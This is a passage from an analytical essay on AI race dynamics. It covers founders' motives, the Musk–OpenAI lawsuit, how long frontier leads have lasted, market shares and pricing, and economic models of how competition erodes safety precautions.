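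By 2017 the founders also feared each other. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. The talks failed, and Musk left in 2018.

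Brockman also thought about money, asking himself in a diary entry from the same period, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Elsewhere in the diary, he wondered whether Musk was the leader he would choose. He could have both sincerely feared a rival's control and wanted a billion dollars, and the documents don't show which mattered more to him.

Sutskever's testimony for the lawsuit shows how far the distrust later spread. He said that before the 2023 dismissal he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said that, during the crisis, directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

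Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced an appeal. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued he sued to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied. The case therefore settled very little about anyone's motives, and its documents are more useful evidence of them than its verdict.

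Other founders have reasoned much as Altman did in 2015. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI over disagreements about its direction. The company has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both Google and OpenAI. Each founder may have been right about the others, but fear of one laboratory helped create three more, and each new laboratory gave the others another rival to worry about.

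People who want no money can still end up racing. Suppose two laboratories each score the future: 100 if they build the AI safely themselves, 20 if the rival builds it safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. If both work carefully, there is no disaster and each is equally likely to finish first, so each expects a score of 60. If only one rushes, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing first, but a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 20, or 74, so both laboratories rush. With the same 20 percent risk whoever wins, each now expects only 48. Neither wants to return to careful work alone, because its expected score would fall to about 24.

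Now suppose the two laboratories trust each other more, and each gives the rival's success a score of 80. Careful work by both is worth 90 to each, and rushing alone is worth only 80, so neither has a reason to rush first. But if one expects the other to rush, it does better by rushing too, scoring 72 rather than about 68. Even laboratories that would be fairly content to see each other win can therefore race if each doubts that the other will work carefully. In both cases, the result is the same whether or not the founders have promised their shares to charity.

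### China, cures and curiosity

Several other motives could make a company hurry, and they don't all respond to the same remedy.

| Main motive | What should persuade the company to slow down |
|---|---|
| Wealth | A binding agreement to share the profits |
| Power | Only a rule that the company cannot escape |
| Fear of a rival's control | Proof that no single party, including the rival, will have control |
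| Competition with China | A safe lead over Chinese developers, or a slowdown there that others can verify |
| Belief in the benefits | Evidence that haste would delay the benefits |
| Scientific ambition | Credit and computing power for slower work |

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that America and its democratic allies have a "tenuous" lead in AI, and it supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. This is also a fear of a rival's control, but the rivals are governments rather than founders. If that fear were the main cause of the race, American companies should care fairly little about which of them is ahead. Yet Musk took OpenAI to court, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic put money into opposing political networks. In the 2015 and 2017 messages, the rival that worried the founders most was Google. Competition with China probably explains Washington's hesitation to slow the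 companies down better than it explains why they race each other. Still, antitrust law makes it risky for American companies to pool their work, so the fact that they don't is weak evidence about what they want.

A company that believes in AI's benefits can reasonably hurry even if it has no rivals. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could one day prevent one percent of those deaths, every month of delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths, and someone who sincerely believed this might accept some risk to avoid them. Anthropic hopes for "a century of progress in a decade" in science. But a cure works equally well if a competitor finds it, so this motive explains speed much better than it explains the wish to be first.

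Scientists like to be first. In 2015, the *New Yorker* reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he kept working on AI despite its dangers. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This may well be true of many researchers, who might work nearly as hard for much less money. But it explains the companies' behavior less well. Scientists earn credit by publishing, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training methods when it released the model in 2023, and gave competition as one of its reasons.

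When founders have had to choose between money and control, they have tended to keep control. Anthropic's founders promised away most of their wealth but created a share that has no financial value but carries a majority of the votes. Altman, who said he had no equity in OpenAI, fought to return after its board removed him. The 2017 talks broke down mainly over who would be in charge. Wealth alone doesn't explain these choices well, but founders who wanted power would have made the same choices as founders who feared what others would do with it.

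Someone who wants power and someone who fears a rival holding it should differ in the limits they accept on themselves. Someone who fears any one person having control should welcome a board or a government that can overrule everybody, as Brockman and Sutskever seemed to in 2017. Anthropic now argues that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, which would include its own. That is some evidence of fear, although such a proposal barely constrains a company until it becomes law and may suit a leading developer for other reasons. It would be better evidence if a founder gave up a deciding vote while rivals kept theirs, or if a company obeyed its own trustees when they told it to wait.

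## How much being first is worth

Fortunes and deciding votes motivate a company to race only if falling behind would mean losing them or failing to gain them (premise 2). Economists have suggested several reasons why an early lead might last. The market since 2023 is a fair test of those reasons because OpenAI started with a very large lead.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) studies how the AI market works. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) surveys the sources of first-mover advantage, mainly to justify the assumption in its model of release timing that the first company to release keeps more than half of the market. Both papers explain why an advantage could exist, but neither measures how large it is.

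### Why a lead might last

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and each extra answer costs little. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion to train in 2026. That is $380 per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $38 for one with 100 million. The bigger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either choice should bring in more customers. As training costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers, although this market is growing too.

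This advantage goes to the biggest company, which may not be the first, and a latecomer with enough money can overcome it. Seventeen months after Elon Musk founded xAI, its Grok-2 model was in the top three on a popular ranking.

Customers also supply data. When they correct a model or reject its answer, the developer can use that feedback to improve the model. Unusual requests help most, because a developer can't easily think of them in advance. A model with more users gets more of these requests, improves faster and attracts still more users. But Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that this loop is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning from more of it. Korinek and Vipra add that most improvements in quality come from sources other than user data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers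 may pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback, which would make the loop stronger than it has been.

Switching AI suppliers can be a nuisance. An AI agent that has managed someone's calendar for a year has learned their habits, and a new one would have to start from scratch. Switching is easier for programmers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying Moonshot's model on the day of its release, using a tool that works with any service built to OpenAI's interface. Willison only had to give the tool a different address and model name. A business that has tested its software carefully with one model would have more work to do, but it would have to repeat much of that work anyway whenever its existing supplier replaced the model.

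A leader may also find it easier to attract staff and capital. Researchers want plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new developer has to pay extra to lure them away. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, calls access to capital "a major moat". OpenAI tried to keep this advantage for itself in October 2024 by making investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals, but Nvidia has since bought shares in Anthropic.

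### How long leads have lasted

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single capabilities index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led it for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed 17 more times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The next-longest lead after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

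Some of those changes left the same company in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks. Globaia, a website that tracks the same index, counts only 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4, so each company's lead lasted roughly three months on average.

The margins are often tiny as well. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. But on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, the same Claude model was nearly 5 points ahead of every other company's best. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on Epoch AI's index. By 23 October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini was closer to the top than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026)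 in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places.

A single ranking also hides which developer is best at each task. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. A bank that wants code and a laboratory that wants calculations could reasonably buy from different developers, so there are several smaller markets to win instead of one.

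### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models limit how much a leader can charge, because any company with enough computers can run a copy and sell access to it. The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release. Raschka measured it at 93 days on 3 December, but it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights a month earlier. The gap has not clearly narrowed over the years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

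Other measurements show the followers further behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 4 months, and Mantell and Stewart put it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. If so, a customer with unusual work would notice a bigger difference than the rankings show.

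The gap could also widen if followers have been relying on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. American developers have accused Chinese ones of this and tightened their defences. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot improved Kimi anyway. One model isn't enough evidence to decide this, particularly since Moonshot could have collected data before the defences were tightened.

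Competition had already driven prices down by 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra report that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods undercut each other until nobody earns more than their costs. In November 2024, people who compared answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models without knowing which was which would have preferred OpenAI's only about 55 percent of the time.

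Since then, customers have gained more from better models than from lower prices. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) written by GPT-4o. In October 2026, according to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also cost $10, although both are far more capable. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi, and Anthropic could evidently charge that much more for a small lead, with a score of 58 to Kimi's 55 on Artificial Analysis' index.

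Whether a customer pays that premium for the best model depends on the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that for many tasks the best models aren't worth their price. Someone who needs 10,000 invoices sorted will take the cheapest model that does it reliably, whereas a chip designer may pay double to avoid one expensive mistake. According to Interconnects, a task becomes much cheaper once open models can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. A leader's extra profit therefore comes mostly from work that only its model can do, and lasts until another model can do it too.

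### What happened to the first mover

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | 39%, plus 30% through Microsoft | Small, no separate figure | 7% |
| Share of business spending on direct access to models, 2026 | Just under 30% | 55% | A distant third |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | No separate figure |

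The 2023 shares come from Korinek and Vipra and the later figures from Pejic. The rows measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much OpenAI has lost. The 55 percent is an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and it leaves out the AI that Google sells as part of its office software and cloud services.

Even so, Anthropic now has much higher revenue than OpenAI, which had the best-known product and a year-long technical lead. Usage data, switching costs and easier hiring didn't keep OpenAI ahead. Pejic blames its decision to put consumers ahead of businesses. ChatGPT is still dominant among consumers, though its lead is shrinking, so habit seems to protect a first mover better with consumers than with businesses.

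Today's fierce competition may not last. Korinek and Vipra point to the internet platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. They see some early signs of the same pattern in AI. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million for a licence.

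People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend signs up. If a shake-out comes, the developers that can pay their bills longest will survive, and those may not be the ones with the best model in any given month.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A short lead would matter much more if it could grow by itself. In what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop, a developer with the best model uses it to write code and run experiments, so its next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again.

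Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 20 percent faster than it would be without AI, and a rival's AI makes its own research 10 percent faster. After a year the leader has done 14.4 months' worth of work and the rival 13.2, so the leader has gained 1.2 months. If the leader's AI triples its speed and the rival's doubles it, the leader gains a year. But if both triple their speed, both progress much faster and neither gains on the other.

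The loop therefore widens a lead only when the leader's tools are clearly better than its rivals'. A rival that can rent the leader's newest model has nearly the same tools, so the models a company keeps for itself matter most. The lead also won't widen if progress gets harder too quickly, because the extra speed will only make up for the extra difficulty.

Korinek and Vipra think the loop already shows in the rapid pace of AI progress, and they cite Google's 2024 announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how fast development moves, because engineers who get their code sooner may still have to wait for computing power or for an experiment to finish.

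However much AI is helping its developers, no company has yet moved far ahead of the others. AI may already be helping all of them by similar amounts, which would speed up the race without deciding who wins.

### Bills that come due whoever leads

Short leads can still be worth racing for, because they can make each week more valuable. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month until a rival matches it and $100 million a month after that. The rival will catch up in two months, and the model will be obsolete in twelve. If the developer releases the model now, it earns $2 billion. If the developer spends another month on tests, it earns $1.5 billion, so the delay costs a quarter of the model's lifetime income. Once the rival has caught up, a further month of waiting costs only $100 million.

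Large fixed bills make being first worth even more. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon alone averages more than $10 billion a year. Borrowing has a similar effect, because interest is due whether or not customers like the latest model. A developer might owe $10 billion next year and expect to earn $12 billion if it leads but only $9 billion if it comes third. Coming third would then leave it out of cash unless somebody lent it more or bought new shares, whereas without the bill it would only have a less profitable year.

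OpenAI comes closest to this position. Pejic reports that its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounting differs. He argues that OpenAI faces a "down-round trap", in which it would have to sell shares at a lower price than before. Whether a lower price would count as a down round depends partly on the definition, since the $1.25 trillion was only an asking price and OpenAI could accept less and still exceed its valuation in the last completed round. But a disappointing price would raise less cash and make employees' shares less attractive, so OpenAI has good reason to show investors an impressive model before the next round or an IPO.

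High fixed costs don't always make it worth rushing a release. A developer with $100 billion in the bank can afford to lose a month's sales, and a release that goes badly wrong could frighten away the investors it was meant to attract. The pressure to rush should be strongest on a developer that spends heavily, has little cash left and must soon raise more. Google is under much less of this pressure because it has advertising profits to draw on.

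### Which rewards depend on rank

A developer's income from routine work depends mainly on whether its model is good enough and cheap enough. Pejic reports that revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI is growing by roughly 50 percent a quarter. If that rate held all year, OpenAI, in second place, earned more in the third quarter than Anthropic did in the first. Chip makers' income depends even less on which developer wins. Nvidia had an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024 and sold to all the leading developers.

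Premium prices for the hardest work depend on a developer's rank, but only within a particular field and usually for a few months. Easy access to capital also depends on rank, and it matters most to developers that are losing money. OpenAI benefits from having come first in 2022 because people are used to using ChatGPT, and it keeps much of that benefit even when another company's model is better.

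Being first would almost entirely determine who gains lasting control over AI, but only if a leader could get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. No lead since 2023 has looked like that. For money, then, premise 2 is only partly true, and being first is worth much less than the fortunes suggest. Still, three years of short leads won't reassure a founder who expects the feedback loop to take hold next year, because on that view the company in front when it starts may stay there.

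## How a race leads each developer to accept more risk

A company that badly wants to come first could still take every precaution the public would like. Competition adds risk only if the company also bears just part of the harm it may cause (premise 3) and the companies respond to each other in ways that leave them all with more risk than they would jointly choose (premise 4). Economic models can't show that AI companies behave like this, but they show which assumptions the conclusion needs and how much it depends on each.

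### How caution unravels

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so the only drawback of taking precautions is a lower chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

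Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e is 1. In the earlier example, the two laboratories that scored a rival's success at 20 out of 100 have an enmity of 0.8.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability counts compared with carelessness. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the gap between the most and least capable teams possible. If μ is 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap, so carelessness rarely decides the race.

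In the simplest version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All n teams are therefore in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. This lack of information makes the race safer than it would be if the teams knew more. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

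To find that s, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. A safe win is worth e more to the team than a rival's safe win, and the AI is safe with probability s, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case it has added d to the chance of disaster for nothing, so the expected cost is d/n. The team has no reason to change its choice when gain and cost are equal:

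s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). If all the teams were more careful than this, each would gain by cutting its precautions a little, and if they were less careful, each would gain by adding a little more.

Suppose there are four teams, μ is 1 and e is 1. If all of them take full precautions, each has a 25 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.25. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 35 percent and its expected payoff to 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315. When the other three do the same, each team's chance returns to 25 percent, but its expected payoff is only 0.225. Another cut would raise a team's expected payoff for the same reason, so the cuts continue until every team's safety level is 0.25. A further cut to 0.15 would lower a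 team's expected payoff from about 0.063 to 0.053. Without any team miscalculating, they now face a 75 percent chance of disaster, and each team's expected payoff is a quarter of what it was at the start.

The same four teams are much safer when they mind losing less.

| Enmity e | Safety level s | Chance of disaster | Each team's expected payoff | Payoff if all took full precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
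| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In each case the teams would choose full precautions if they decided together, because precautions don't affect any team's chance of winning when all teams take the same ones. All of the risk in the table therefore comes from competition.

Teams can have high enmity without disliking each other. If they care only about money and a disaster would leave them all with nothing, enmity, e, is the fraction of the winner's reward that a loser misses. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion and each loser gets $75 billion. Then e is 0.25, and four companies with μ = 1 take full precautions. If the winner instead gets $10 billion and the losers get nothing, e is 1 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent, even though far less money is at stake. In this model, the danger depends on the ratio of a loser's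 reward to the winner's, not on the size of the rewards.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with a pledge by every company to give away part of its profits if it wins. The pledge has the same effect on the companies' choices as lower enmity. If the winner gives away half, and every company values the chosen causes as highly as its own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 75 to 50 percent. But if the companies see no value in those causes, the pledge doesn't change their choices, because the winner keeps less and the losers still get nothing they want. By the same reasoning, a founder's promise to fund malaria research reduces a rival's fear of losing only if the rival also cares about malaria.

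The 2013 model leaves out time. Delay in itself doesn't hurt the teams, so if they acted together they would wait for perfect safety, which no real company would do. The model also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the prize and how much from harm that the teams don't take into account.

### The prize and the harm that companies don't count

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies from when AI can automate the engineering of AI models until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

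More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. A company that goes slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months running dangerous models. Gan assumes in the baseline that the added knowledge reduces danger more than the extra months increase it. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even companies that could decide together would go at full speed.

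A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. Without a catastrophe, each company keeps some value whatever its rank, and one also wins a prize. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied.

Suppose three companies are equally likely to win the prize, which is worth $300 billion, and each is worth $100 billion without it. Each company then expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. If one of them delayed by a month, its chance of winning would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, which would cost it about $5 billion. It would also receive everything a month later, which would cost another $0.5 billion at 3 percent annual interest.

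Suppose also that a month's delay by one company makes it 1 percent more likely that everyone avoids catastrophe. That is worth 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion, to the company, which is less than it would lose by waiting alone, so it doesn't wait. The extra safety is also worth $2 billion to each of its rivals, but the company doesn't count that. If all three waited, each would gain about $6 billion from the extra safety and lose only $0.5 billion, because their odds of winning the prize would stay the same. Each would therefore be about $5.5 billion better off.

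Gan calls the safety gained when all the companies slow down by a month the value of a month, V. It is a reduction in accumulated hazard, which is not quite the same as percentage points of risk. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, for example, a month worth 8.3 percent lowers it by about two points. Companies under a common rule accept another month as long as V is higher than r, the monthly cost of waiting. Racing companies stop accepting delay much sooner, at the point where

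V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start affects who wins the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

The 0.25 is ordinary impatience, and it would remain under a common rule. The 0.50 comes from harm that the company doesn't count. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, so a month must be worth three times as much before it will wait. The 7.5 comes from the competition for the prize. A month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of the company's stake, as with the $5 billion out of $200 billion in the example, and multiplying by the same factor of three gives 7.5. A racing company therefore rejects any month of delay worth less than 8.3 percent,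 while companies under a common rule would accept one worth only 0.25 percent.

In the baseline, the racing companies spend half of their computing power on making models more capable. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies jointly, they finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. They then spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, but still make progress because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months. It is hard to imagine companies or governments waiting that long. If the rule can add no more than a year, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, with the companies finishing in 30 months.

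The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from August 2026, which gave them "for the sake of example", not as forecasts. Gan also imposes the racing speed, by assuming that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research and then choosing the κ that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and what would happen if someone weakened it, but not that competition would produce a race this fast.

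The results for different prizes bear most directly on concentrated wealth. Gan keeps κ fixed and changes only the prize.

| Prize compared with a company's value without it | Prize share π | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 8% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 0.75 | 95% | 81% |

Under a common rule the chance is 6 percent in all three cases, because one of the companies gets the prize whatever their common speed. The last increase in the prize adds little risk, because by then the companies are already putting everything they don't spend on safety research into capability. As in the 2013 model, how hard the companies race depends on the size of the prize relative to what a company keeps anyway, so doubling both would not make them race harder.

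Halving the advantage of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, just as halving the prize share does, because the formula multiplies κ by π. Short leads and easy switching between suppliers, as in the AI market since 2023, would therefore weaken the race even if the prize remained very large.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Even without a prize, companies count only part of the harm they may cause. Gan removes one force at a time to estimate how much risk each adds.

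| What makes each company hurry, besides impatience | It waits only if a month is worth | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and uncounted harm | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first count all the risk that their own speed adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

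The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. A race this fast requires both the prize and the undercounted hazard, so quoting only the 91 percent makes the prize look like almost the whole cause.

The contest also accounts for less of the gap when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, ending the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so uncounted harm is then the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and uncounted harm would together push the companies beyond the assumed racing speed even without the contest. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates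 of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, although these don't assume development at full speed.

This result weakens the argument that fortunes drive the race. In this model, competition can still make companies too hasty when a catastrophe is unlikely, but mostly because other people bear the harm. Confiscating the prize would then help fairly little, whereas it would help a great deal in the baseline, where the danger is very high.

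### The executives' own survival

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It*, puts the earlier objection to premise 3 this way: "If everyone dies, they die too."

In the 2013 model, caring about survival makes people more careful. If an executive values life without victory at 3 and victory would add 1, losing the race leaves the executive with a quarter less than winning would, so e is 0.25. The first table shows that four teams led by such people take full precautions when μ is 1, so the objection succeeds in this case.

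It fails if carelessness brings a bigger advantage. Suppose μ is only 0.2. If every team starts with full precautions, one that accepts a 5 percent chance of disaster if it wins can double its chance of winning, from 25 to 50 percent. The other teams then cut their precautions too, and the equilibrium safety level is μ/(ne), which is 0.2 here. Four people who value their lives three times as much as victory therefore face an 80 percent chance of death.

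Some executives also seem willing to accept a considerable risk to their own lives. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". If Anyone Builds It contrasts such attitudes with bridge engineering, where engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. It suggests that calculation only partly explains the behaviour, and that AI researchers have become used to high risks and too hopeful about their own plans. If so, fear of death does little to slow them down, because they don't really expect to die.

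Even a sensible person may accept a risk that the public would refuse. Climbers on Everest accept roughly a one percent chance of dying, and few people would stop them, because they are mostly risking their own lives. An executive who accepts a one percent chance of human extinction takes the same personal risk, but the expected loss is 80 million lives. The executive may also have more to gain than most people, such as a place in history or a cure for ageing within their lifetime.

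In a lesser disaster, the executives would all survive, and their company could lose no more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $1 billion but adds a 0.4 percent chance that criminals use it to do $1 trillion of damage to hospitals and power grids. The expected damage is $4 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.8 billion, so the early release looks profitable. A company worth $20 billion would expect to lose only $0.08 billion. Executives who had already sold shares would probably keep the money. A nearly bankrupt developer has the least to fear from liability and may also most need a successful release.

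### When others will go ahead anyway

An executive can also fear a catastrophe and still think that holding back would not prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyzes this situation for two rivals deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

Suppose a safe AI would be worth $1 trillion to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the rival. Deployment costs $100 billion and carries a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side $2 trillion. On average, the leader gains $500 billion from the AI, loses $1 trillion to catastrophe, and spends $100 billion on deployment, for a net loss of $600 billion. The follower expects to lose $1 trillion, because it faces the same catastrophe with no chance of the benefit. If one of them is certain to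 deploy, each developer is therefore $400 billion better off as the leader than as the follower.

If the catastrophe were twice as costly, the leader would expect to lose $1.6 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, so the difference would still be $400 billion. Both sides suffer the same expected damage whoever leads, so that damage doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Similarly, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are enough firms, they race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

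The prospect of a larger catastrophe can even make a company hurry more, if it thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose the leader in the first example believes that its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 50 percent. It then believes that going first lowers the chance of a $2 trillion loss by 10 percentage points, which makes going first worth an extra $200 billion to it. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, and both companies have it if each thinks it is the safer one. Anthropic's founders may have been right that they would be more careful than others, but a careless company that believed the same about itself would have the same incentive to hurry.

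All of this depends on the rival deploying. If neither side deploys, both get nothing, which is much better than losing $600 billion. A company that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, out of self-interest. With these numbers, neither side gains by breaking such a truce if the chance of catastrophe is above 30 percent. At 10 percent, breaking it is worth an expected $600 billion. Fear for themselves can therefore keep companies in a truce when the danger is high, but it can't bring them into one if each expects the other to deploy.

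Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion using a model of two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. A disaster ends both firms' future profits, which is the only harm the firms count. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader makes its own future profits safer by pausing. If the firms also counted some of the harm to society, restraint would be easier still.

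This is the best support for the objection from survival, since it shows that selfish companies don't always race to disaster. It also shows why "they will build it anyway" can be a poor excuse for a large company. A single engineer who resigns may change almost nothing, but in Gan's baseline, one company that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule. Unlike real companies, however, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how great the danger is. If one company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and another's put it at 1 percent, the first may want a truce that the second sees no reason to keep.

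## What makes a race more or less dangerous

The risk that competition adds depends on the prize and on four other conditions: how many developers compete, how dangerous the technology is, what rivals know about each other, and how much a developer can learn by letting someone else release first. Economists have modelled all four, and some of their results conflict because their assumptions differ.

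### The number of developers

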